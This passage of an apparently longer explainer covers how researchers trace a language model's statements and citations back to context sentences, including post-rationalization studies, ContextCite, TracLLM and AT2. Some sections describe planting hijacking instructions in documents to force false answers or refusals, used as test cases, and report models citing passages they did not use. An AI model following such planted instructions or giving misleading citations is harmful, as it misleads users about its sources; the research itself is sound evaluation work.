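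Wallat and colleagues focus mainly on the reverse case, in which the cited document supports the answer but didn't lead the model to it. They suspect that models often answer from memory and then look for a document that matches, which they call post-rationalization. Suppose a model already knows the capital of Germany. It answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The output is identical whether or not the model used the document. If it instead cites a document about Berlin's nightlife, the citation also fails to support the answer, and a reader might notice.

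Because correct citations look the same in both cases, the researchers needed an indirect test. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the documents shouldn't change the citations as long as the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. They gave it questions that real users had typed into a search engine, with five Wikipedia passages for each.

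The researchers then took a cited phrase from an answer, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and ran the model again. If the model cited the altered document for that phrase, they counted this as a sign of post-rationalization. This happened in 12% of cases when the altered document was random, 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

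### What the planted words show

Appending a phrase changes the input, so the model may not write the same answer again. The old phrase reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers. The researchers altered documents for 1,344 questions, but the 12% is 116 out of the 936 cases in which the phrase came back. If they calculated the 57% in the same way, it corresponds to about 36% to 40% of all the altered cases.

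Wallat and colleagues also had no control condition to show how often the model would have cited the same document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with one. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and planted four consecutive words from one of its sentences in another passage. Then they subtracted the rate at which the model cited that passage without the planted words:

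attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

The table compares the two studies on questions from the same collection, Natural Questions. The figures for Command R+ have no control subtracted.

| Where the words were planted | Command R+ (Wallat and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B (Khan and Bhuyan) |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% | 10.8% |
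| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |

For relevant but uncited passages, the missing control doesn't explain the gap between 57% and 14%. Khan and Bhuyan had their model always pick the most probable token, so removing the planted words restores the original prompt and reproduces the original answer. These passages were selected because that answer didn't cite them, so the control rate is zero.

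A more likely explanation is the citation format. Command R+ could attach several documents to one phrase (in one example it cited three for the title of a novel), so it could add the altered document and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage. In one of their cases, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. The lower rate thus measures a more serious failure. The models and planted phrases also differ, so the format is probably not the only cause.

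The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan chose 69 passages that Qwen2.5-7B had cited before they planted anything, so the control is 69 out of 69 if a citation anywhere in the answer counts. By the same count, the model cited the altered passage in 58 of 69 cases, or 84%, so this high rate doesn't show that the alteration prompted the citations. When they counted only citations for the sentence in question, the figure was 9 out of 69, the 13.0% in the table. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the specific phrase, so citations elsewhere in the answer probably don't explain their 55%.

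The rate also depends heavily on the material, so a single percentage can't describe a model's citations in general. For relevant but uncited passages, it was 14.8% on another set of questions about Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third set, and 2.9% on a set with web pages and longer answers.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable interpretation of these results. The altered passage does contain part of the claim's wording, because the researchers planted it there, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. Citing the altered passage might therefore count as following instructions. This explanation is more plausible for some cases than for others. "Heath Ledger plays the" isn't a complete claim, and a careful reader would be unlikely to cite it over an article that states the whole fact. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how many cases were of this kind.

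Neither test establishes where the answer came from, which is a bigger gap. Post-rationalization means answering from memory and adding a source afterward, but the article on Heath Ledger was in the context, and Qwen2.5-7B may well have used it to write the answer before attaching the wrong citation number. The tests do show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage it didn't need. This is enough to rule out citations as evidence of what caused an answer, whether or not the model relied on memory.

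Both models date from 2024 and are far behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the rates may be very different for current assistants. The same caution applies, though, because a citation is still text the model writes, not a record of what it used.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model. They gave it simple factual questions, each with a one-sentence document that was either relevant or irrelevant. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The instructions were to cite the document only if it contained relevant information, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

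The researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model once with each document and copied some of its internal activations from one run into the other. They measured the effect on its next token by comparing the likelihood of an opening bracket, which begins a citation, with that of a period, which ends the sentence.

One influential location was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, but the activations at that word depended on whether the document had also mentioned Uganda. Swapping those activations between the runs was enough to restore or break the citation. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the document and the question, in a process that may run alongside answer generation.

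They could also change the citations while barely changing the answers. When they amplified the relevant components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had been missing, with a negligible effect on the accuracy of its answers. Weakening a set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and made slightly fewer answers correct. If citing and answering were a single process, we would expect these changes to affect the answers more.

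The evidence for name matching is weaker than it looks, because the irrelevant documents were random facts of the same type, such as another country's capital. Documents that shared a name with the question therefore tended to be the relevant ones, and a model that properly judged relevance would also need to register the name. A better test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

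If models do cite by matching names, their citations would be particularly unhelpful when a model has confused one condition with another. Both dosage sentences in the leaflet are about the same tablets, and the cactus article's advice for both seasons is about the same plants. A name match can lead to the right document, but it can't show which of two neighboring sentences the model used.

### Training models to cite what they used

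Training models to answer correctly did not significantly improve how honestly they cited in Khan and Bhuyan's test of three search agents, which are models that look up information before they answer. Their developers had trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, rewarding them mainly for correct final answers. On Natural Questions, with the words planted in a relevant but uncited passage, the agents had rates of 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original model. Across all four sets of questions, the only statistically significant change was for the worse, an increase of 3.0 percentage points for the agent R-Search on the web pages.

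The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement. The agents also worked from fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches. Still, the result isn't surprising, because the reward didn't depend on the citations.

One remedy is to reward the citations themselves. *SelfCite* (2025) does this with ablation, giving a citation a higher reward if removing the cited sentences makes the statement less probable. Context attribution uses the same causal test. The model being trained can compute these probabilities, so nobody has to label citations by hand. In principle, the model learns to cite the sentences that an attribution method would otherwise have to find afterward.

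Khan and Bhuyan propose another reward, which they haven't tried. During training, a program would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage and penalize the model if its citation moved to that passage. This would take little compute, but a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, without getting better at citing what it used. An ablation reward is harder to satisfy with such a shortcut because it depends on the cited text itself.

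Even when a model is rewarded for citing the text that caused its statement, researchers may still grade its citations by whether the text supports the statement. *SelfCite* reports citation precision, recall and F1, which combines the two, on five sets of tasks with long documents. Precision usually means the share of citations that support their statements, and recall means the share of statements that are supported by their citations. For comparison, the paper lists average F1 scores of 65.6 for GPT-4o and 67.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old models. These scores are useful for readers who want to confirm a true statement, but they are a poor measure of whether citations expose misreadings, because a citation to the misread sentence would count as wrong.

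## How does ContextCite find the sentences behind a statement?

In the cactus example, ContextCite removed random sets of sentences, a technique called ablation, and measured how probable the model's statement remained each time. It then fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from which sentences are still present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

### The algorithm

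For a context C, a question Q and a statement in the model's answer, ContextCite takes these steps:

1. Split the context into d sources, normally sentences.
2. Draw n random ablation vectors. An ablation vector v is a list of d ones and zeros, with a 1 for each sentence that stays and a 0 for each sentence that goes. Each sentence has an even chance of staying.
3. For each vector, join the remaining sentences into a shorter context, ABLATE(C, v), and compute the probability that the model would now write the original statement: f(v) = p(statement | ABLATE(C, v), Q, answer so far).
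4. Convert each probability to log-odds: g(v) = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ).
5. Fit a linear formula to the results: ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.
6. Use the weight wᵢ as the attribution score of sentence i.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the fitted formula a surrogate model, because it stands in for the language model when we want to know what removing a sentence would do. They fit it with LASSO, a form of linear regression that chooses b and the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

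(1/2n) · Σⱼ ( g(vⱼ) − b − w·vⱼ )² + λ · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The first part is the prediction error over the n ablations. The second part is a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues always use 0.01.

### A worked example

Suppose the medicine leaflet has a third sentence, "Missing a tablet does no harm", after the usual dose and the dose for kidney patients. The model again tells a healthy adult, "Take one tablet every two days." Suppose also that the log-odds of this answer follow a linear formula exactly, with an intercept of −3 and weights of 0, 4 and 1. (These numbers are invented.)

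| Sentences in the context | Log-odds | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −3 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 2 | 0.881 |
| All but the first | −3 + 4 + 1 = 2 | 0.881 |
| All but the second | −3 + 0 + 1 = −2 | 0.119 |
| All but the third | −3 + 0 + 4 = 1 | 0.731 |
| None | −3 | 0.047 |

The second sentence, about kidney disease, is the main cause of the answer. Its weight of 4 means including it multiplies the odds of the answer by e⁴, or about 55. The third sentence has a small effect, perhaps because it makes a lower dose seem acceptable. The intercept is the log-odds of the answer when the model has only the question and its training to rely on.

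The first sentence, which contains the correct dose, scores 0 here. With a real model, it could easily score below 0, because removing the correct dose might make the wrong one more probable.

LASSO's penalty would shrink these weights. Fitting the formula to all eight possible ablations of this leaflet with λ = 0.01 would give weights of 0, 3.96 and 0.96. With λ = 0.3, the weights would be 0, 2.8 and 0, so the third sentence would disappear from the explanation.

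### Why log-odds, and why a linear formula

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but a linear formula fitted to them could predict 1.2. Log-odds have no such limits, and the effects of separate sentences add up more easily on that scale. In the example, the third sentence raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881 when the second is present, and from 0.047 to 0.119 when the other two are missing. Those are gains of 0.150 and 0.072, but the gain in log-odds is 1 in both cases.

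Scores for different statements aren't comparable. A context sentence that affects many tokens can change the log-odds enormously, because the tokens' probabilities multiply. In examples that Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew at random, the top score was 34.3 for a long sentence in a news summary and 1.82 for a one-sentence answer about a musician. A context sentence that scores 2 could therefore be the strongest influence on one statement but have little effect on another.

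Each weight in a linear formula is already a score, but real models may not behave linearly. For example, if either of two sentences is enough to produce a statement, removing one does nothing and removing both does a lot, and no set of weights can reproduce that. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that surrogates of this kind have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models. Users can still test the formula on their own example, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest, by setting a few ablations aside and checking whether the formula predicts them.

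The linear formula fits well in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' main example. They gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the Wikipedia article on Antarctica's climate and asked what the weather is like there in January. The article has 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 ablations. Two sentences had scores of 58.1 and 33.9, while a third, on how dry the continent is, had 3.06. Removing both top sentences at once changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

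The model's answer in this example also contains a misreading, although the paper uses the example only to illustrate the linear fit. One of the two top-scoring sentences gives monthly mean temperatures at McMurdo Station, a research base, as ranging from −26 °C in August to −3 °C in January. The model dropped August and wrote that the temperature there in January ranges from −26 °C to −3 °C. Because the source sentence has a high score, a reader can find it quickly and see the mistake.

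### Why a sparse formula

The Antarctica example has 98 unknown weights and only 32 measurements, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and ordinary regression can't identify the right one. LASSO can still estimate the weights if most of the true weights are close to zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether that holds. In 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, they removed one sentence at a time and counted it as relevant if its removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. In 95% of cases, a statement by Llama-3-8B had at most 11 relevant sentences when the model was summarizing a news article, and at most 6 when it was answering a question from a Wikipedia article.

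ContextCite can use few ablations when few sentences matter. A known result in statistics is that the number needed grows roughly as k · log(d), where k is the number of relevant sentences and d is the total. Doubling the Antarctica article to 196 sentences would require only about 15% more ablations if the number of relevant sentences stayed the same. The formula leaves out a constant, so the evidence that 32 ablations are enough comes from the experiments.

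Random ablation also gives more information per run than removing sentences one at a time. With 32 random ablations, each sentence is absent from about 16, so every run gives some information about every sentence.

The even chance of removal distinguishes ContextCite from LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers' decisions. LIME also fits a sparse linear formula to random ablations, but it gives more weight to those that remove little. ContextCite weights all ablations equally, so its formula has to hold for contexts with half of their sentences missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP, a method related to LIME that gives the most weight to ablations that remove almost everything or almost nothing. ContextCite was better at identifying influential sentences, especially with few ablations, although *TracLLM* (2025) later found that it performed sub-optimally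 on long contexts.

### Why the statement stays fixed

ContextCite removes sentences from the context and measures the probability of the original statement. It doesn't generate a new answer, so nobody has to decide whether "one tablet every other day" counts as the same statement. Measuring probability also shows partial effects. If removing a sentence lowers a statement's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the model may well write the same words again, and comparing answers would miss the change.

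Keeping the text fixed also reduces the computation needed to trace further statements. Each run on a shortened context gives the probability of every token in the answer, so the same 32 runs can be used for every statement. Only the regression has to be repeated, and it takes very little computation.

The earlier part of the answer also stays fixed. ContextCite therefore measures what a context sentence contributes beyond what the model has already written, so a statement that merely follows from the previous one may get no sources.

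Sentences can also score low when the context supports the statement. Given an article on the Australian politician Robert Askin, Llama-3-8B wrote that he represented the Liberal Party. No sentence scored above 0.039, even though the article links him to the Liberals. As with the claim about root rot, we can't tell from the scores alone whether they are low because the model had learned this in training or because the article repeats it.

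### Two tests of an attribution

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use ablation to compare attribution methods, whatever the methods are based on.

Their first test is the top-k log-probability drop. It removes the k sentences with the highest scores and measures how far the logarithm of the statement's probability falls:

drop = log p(statement | full context) − log p(statement | context without the top k)

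In the leaflet example with k = 1, we remove the sentence on kidney disease, and the log-probability drops by log 0.881 − log 0.119 = 2.00. The log-odds fall by 4, but the test uses log-probabilities. With k = 2, the drop is 2.92. A larger drop means a method has found more influential sentences.

The second test, the linear datamodeling score, covers the whole set of scores. *TRAK* (2023) introduced it for methods that trace a model's behavior to its training data. The test draws random ablations and adds up the scores of the sentences that each one keeps. It then compares these sums with the actual probabilities:

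LDS = ρ( actual probabilities f(v₁), …, f(vₘ); sums of scores for v₁, …, vₘ )

Here ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the ablations are in the same order in both lists and −1 when the orders are opposite. The true weights of the leaflet example score 1.

A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose it swapped the last two scores in the leaflet example, giving 0, 1 and 4. Its linear datamodeling score over all eight ablations would still be 0.8. But it would identify the harmless sentence about missed tablets as the main cause, and its top-1 drop would be only 0.19. The top-1 drop is more informative for finding a misreading, because a reader will usually look at the highest-scoring sentence first.

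*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects. In the leaflet example, scores of 0, 2 and 1 would get a perfect correlation of 1, even though the second sentence's score is half its actual effect. Researchers still use both tests, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes them as the existing measures.

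### The 2024 evaluation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, both small models by 2024 standards. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and scored every sentence of each answer separately.

| Dataset | Task | Average sentences in the context | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | Answer a question from a Wikipedia article | 165.8 | 872 |
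| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several short documents | 42.0 | 94 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Summarize a news article | 32.4 | 172 |

They ran ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations and compared it with four simpler methods:

- Leave-one-out removes each sentence in turn and records the drop in log-probability.
- The attention method adds up the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones.
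- The gradient method measures how sensitive the statement's probability is to small changes in the numbers that represent a sentence inside the model.
- The similarity method compares the meaning of each sentence with that of the statement, using a separate model.

With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four on both tests, and more ablations could improve it. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so it is hard to rely on for a new model. In smaller tests on Llama-3-70B, ContextCite also beat the simpler methods tested. Its linear datamodeling scores were lower when the researchers scored single words instead of sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do.

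No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out tries removing each sentence individually. However, it needs one run per sentence, which averages about 166 runs on TyDi QA. The average CNN/DailyMail article has only 32 sentences, so ContextCite with 32 ablations saves no runs there.

Both tests give ContextCite somewhat of an advantage because they measure the effects of ablation, and ContextCite estimates its scores from ablations while the similarity method doesn't use them. This is fair if the goal is to find sentences whose removal affects the model's output, but it makes independent evidence more valuable.

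In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite was effective at finding these sentences compared with simpler methods. But the sentences a person needs may differ from those the model used, especially when the model is wrong.

Planted instructions give a clearer test, because the researchers know what caused the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted text into documents to hijack the model's answer and kept the cases where this worked. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of 91 cases. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of cases with instructions written by hand and 85% with text optimized by a program, but there were only about 20 cases of each kind. The paper's summary figure of more than 95% is therefore too high for Phi-3-mini.

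In one of the failures, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town in New York after the researchers planted text designed to make it refuse. ContextCite traced the refusal to a different sentence, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite was probably right.

In another case, a planted instruction told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. The model did so but otherwise drew on the original article, and the instruction did not get the top score. This is closer to a typical misreading, in which a mostly correct answer contains one wrong detail. The result suggests scoring a short phrase that contains the doubtful detail instead of the whole answer.

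None of these experiments measured how often ContextCite finds the sentence behind a misreading. In separate experiments, the researchers used ContextCite's scores to help a model check its own answers and to shorten the context before asking the model again.

### Cost and access

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The figure is probably lower, since the shortened contexts are about half as long on average. The runs don't depend on one another, so they can all be done in parallel. A user can also trace an answer only when a statement in it looks doubtful. The extra computation may be acceptable for someone checking a contract, but it would hardly be practical for every answer from a service that handles millions of questions.

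Access is often the bigger obstacle. ContextCite needs the probability that the model assigns to each token of a given statement. Anyone who runs an open model can compute this, but many commercial interfaces return only text:

- On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked why these models no longer returned token probabilities. The reply was that this was intended for all 3.x models.
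- Anthropic's Chinese-language guide *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, on using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty.
- *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that rules them out for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer did get them from those two models by switching the reasoning off.

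Even an interface that returns probabilities may not return the ones ContextCite needs. The documentation for LangChain, a software library for building on language models, describes OpenAI's option as returning probabilities for the tokens that the model generates. ContextCite needs the probability of a statement chosen in advance, and the model may no longer write that statement once a sentence is removed from the context.

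Substituting an open model doesn't solve the problem, because a finding about what caused an answer holds only for the model that wrote it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a separate network on the model's prompts and answers, which requires only the text.

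## What other methods trace a statement to its context?

ContextCite is hard to use mainly because it takes a lot of computation and requires token probabilities. Researchers have since built methods that need less computation, handle long documents better, score single words, or trace a statement back through a model's reasoning. Most of them still remove text and measure the effect, but they differ in what they remove and how many times they run the model.

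### Leave-one-out and its shortcuts

Leave-one-out scores each source by how far the statement's log-probability falls when that source is removed. This requires running the model once with the full context and once more for each source, which is slow for a long document.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to approximate these scores. The first is caching. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing a sentence doesn't change the model's internal results for the text before it. Storing and reusing those results saves about half of the computation in theory, and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice. Caching doesn't change the scores, apart from rounding errors.

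The second shortcut is a hierarchical search, which removes whole paragraphs first and then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. Suppose a document has 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, and the search keeps two paragraphs. It needs ten long runs and twenty short ones instead of 100 long ones, or about a seventh of the work. This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. On HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

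This search could miss the source of an error when the model confuses conditions. A paragraph may contain both the sentence that the model misread and the correct sentence, which makes the wrong answer less probable. Removing the whole paragraph could leave the wrong answer's probability almost unchanged, so the search would discard the paragraph that explains the error.

The third shortcut is to let a smaller model from the same family, a proxy, compute the scores. The large model writes the answer, and the proxy only measures how probable that answer is with and without each sentence. On HotpotQA, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model. Even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. A more cautious version uses the proxy only to discard unimportant sentences and rescores the rest with the large model. When the 8-billion-parameter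 proxy kept just ten sentences, they included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores.

These correlations are for answers in general, not errors specifically. A small model may not tend to make the same mistake as a large one, so there is less reason to trust a proxy's scores for a misreading until someone tests them.

Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so tracing an answer took about a thirtieth as long as generating it. Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. But they defined accuracy as agreement with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite doesn't try to reproduce.

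### Sharing credit between sources

Leave-one-out can give misleading scores when sources depend on one another. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a source's average contribution over all the orders in which the sources could be added to an empty context. For n sources, with v(R) as the probability of the statement when the context contains only the set R, the Shapley value of source i is

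φᵢ = Σ over all sets R without i of [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

In an example from *TracLLM*, the model needs two sources, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", to produce the statement "Alice is taller than Charlie". In the opposite case, each source gives the answer by itself. The table compares the two cases using invented probabilities.

| | Both sources needed | Either source enough |
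|---|---|---|
| Probability with no source | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with one source | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Effect of removing one from the full context | 0.7 | 0 |
| Effect of one source on its own | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When both sources are needed, the first one added contributes 0.1 and the second contributes 0.7, so each source's Shapley value is the average, 0.4. When either source is enough, the first contributes 0.8 and the second contributes nothing, which also averages 0.4. The Shapley value therefore gives both sources credit in both situations, but it doesn't show which situation applies. By comparison, removing one source has no effect when either is enough, and testing one source alone gives only 0.1 when both are needed.

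Exact calculation is impractical for long documents because even 20 sources have more than a million possible subsets. Researchers usually estimate the value from a few random orderings of the sources instead.

### Searching long documents

To avoid scoring every passage separately, TracLLM divides the context into a few large groups, scores each group and keeps the best K. It then splits those in half and repeats the process until each group holds one passage. With 200 passages and K = 5, it starts with eight groups of 25 and finishes after six rounds. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages, so doubling the document adds about one round.

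For each group, the method computes the effect of the group on its own, the effect of removing it, and a version of the Shapley value that averages only the largest 20% of the contributions. It keeps the highest of the three. In the table above, this would detect the 0.7 and the 0.8 that the ordinary average reduces to 0.4.

To test this, the researchers planted in long documents an instruction to give a false answer, then used each method to find the five passages most responsible for the model's answer. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on documents that averaged about 11,200 words. Precision is the share of the five passages that contained planted text.

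| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley value from five random orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| ContextCite with 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4 |

The experimental design explains much of this ranking. Each document contained five copies of the instruction, so removing one copy left four others to produce the same answer. The repetition probably hurt ContextCite's results too, since random ablations that give each passage an even chance of removal remove all five copies only about once in 32 tries. Because each copy alone was enough to mislead the model, testing each passage on its own did as well as TracLLM, in a hundredth of the time.

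TracLLM's advantage over testing each passage alone was larger in harder cases. With a single planted text, TracLLM found 93% of the passages containing the instruction, averaged over three sets of documents, compared with 84% for testing each passage alone. When two planted texts misled the model only in combination, TracLLM found 95%, compared with 14%. A misreading can also depend on two passages, for instance when a model attaches a figure from one to a name from the other.

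In the experiment with combined texts, TracLLM used GPT-4o-mini without needing token probabilities. It removed passages, had the model answer again, and measured how many words and phrases the new answer shared with the original. The method can therefore be used with commercial services that return only text. However, this version would miss a passage that makes an answer less probable without changing its wording.

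*TracLLM* also proves that its search succeeds under either of two simple conditions, though real models rarely meet them. If the model gives an answer exactly when all of certain passages are present, or exactly when at least one of them is, TracLLM with Shapley values will find them all, provided K is large enough.

The paper also applies the method to a well-known mistake. Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its search results included a joking Reddit comment. Anyone who traces the suggestion to that comment can immediately see that the system treated a joke as advice.

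### Scores for single words

A sentence in an answer may combine a name, a date and a number from different parts of the context, and a single score for the whole sentence can hide this. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces each token of the answer to individual tokens of the context without running the model on shortened contexts.

The method stores every token of the context together with a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the preceding text inside a model. To trace an answer token, it finds the K stored states most similar to the hidden state just before that token. Each of these votes for the token that followed it in the context, and closer matches get more weight. The vote counts as 1 if it selects the token that the model wrote and 0 otherwise. The score of a context token is its Shapley value in this vote. For this kind of vote, calculating exact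 Shapley values takes time that grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the method needs no random sampling.

Xiao and colleagues report token-level accuracy 11% to 23% higher than that of earlier methods on two datasets. The approach suits numbers and names, which models often copy exactly. If an answer contains "every two days", the method could trace the "two" to the same word in the leaflet's sentence on kidney disease.

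TokenShapley can give a context token a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer. The leaflet doesn't contain the word "other", so if the model wrote "every other day", the method couldn't trace "other" to any token in the leaflet. The method also measures resemblance rather than what the model would have written without the document. It could assign a source to a number the model recalled from training because the same number appears in a similar sentence. TokenShapley can therefore suggest where a detail came from, but confirming that the document caused it still requires a removal test.

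### Learning which attention heads to trust

A model already computes attention weights as it writes, so using them to trace a statement to its context takes little extra computation. But a model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights, and the weights from many heads are a poor guide to which parts of the context influenced the statement. Simply averaging the weights across heads is therefore unreliable.

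Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head a coefficient that reflects how far to trust it. Their method, AT2, scores a source s as

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(s)

Here aₕ(s) is the attention from head h to source s, averaged over the tokens of the statement, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations on a set of training examples. It adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the sources left in the context and the log-odds of the statement.

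An example shows why heads need separate coefficients. Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, read a report on an American football game and wrote that a kicker had scored field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly those three numbers in the report. Two other heads concentrated on apparently unrelated words.

Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model, which is enough for ContextCite to trace 2,000 answers. Once trained, AT2 needs no ablations for new answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, tracing took less than half the time of a single run, even when the program had to recompute the attention weights. The coefficients also carry over between tasks. Those learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task being tested.

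AT2 performed about as well as a ContextCite-style formula with many ablations on the top-5 log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score, and it consistently beat averaged attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2's scores to select the most important passages for HotpotQA questions, then asked the models again with those passages. The answers improved more than when they selected passages with 32 ablations per question.

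AT2 requires access to a model's attention weights, so only people using open models or companies running their own models can use it. It suits a service that checks many answers from one model, but a person with one doubtful answer would do better to run the ablations directly.

The researchers also applied AT2 to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out its thoughts before it answers. The sources included sentences from these thoughts as well as from any document. They trained AT2 on problems in law, logic and mathematics, and tested it on questions about passages and questions of opinion. AT2 again did about as well as running many ablations for each example. If a final answer is wrong, AT2 can show which thought it depended on, but the reader still has to find out where that thought came from.

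### Following influence through a model's reasoning

Suppose a reasoning model reads the leaflet and a healthy adult asks how to take the tablets. The model writes in its reasoning, "The dose is one tablet every two days," and then answers, "Take one tablet every two days." The misreading happened in the reasoning, and the answer repeats it. If we trace the answer while keeping the reasoning fixed, removing the leaflet's sentence on kidney disease may barely change the answer, because the model can copy the dose from its reasoning. A checker might then wrongly conclude that the model invented the dose rather than misread the leaflet.

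Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with CAGE, which passes influence along through earlier generated text. It can use almost any attribution method to score how strongly each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on the sentences generated before it. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. The total influence of a prompt sentence p on a generated sentence t is then

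total(p → t) = direct(p → t) + Σ over earlier generated sentences g of direct(g → t) · total(p → g)

With invented numbers, the leaflet example looks like this:

| | Kidney sentence | Usual dose | Question | Reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on the reasoning step | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Direct influence on the answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Total influence on the answer | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.18 | – |

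The total for the kidney sentence is 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.69. A reader who saw only the direct influences on the answer would have no reason to look at that sentence, but it has the highest total.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with four models and five underlying attribution methods on arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. They knew which sentences each solution required, and counted one as covered if it received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the influence. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The large gains came from two methods that replace or blank out sentences. With one of these, coverage on Llama 3 8B rose from 0.26 to 0.44. No combination exceeded 0.64, so even with CAGE the scores often missed required sentences or weighted them unevenly. In separate tests that removed the highest-scoring sentences first,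 CAGE beat the direct scores every time.

The coverage measure assumes that every required sentence should matter about equally, but a model may not actually reason that way. The padding was also easy to ignore, since it was just the words "Unrelated sentence."

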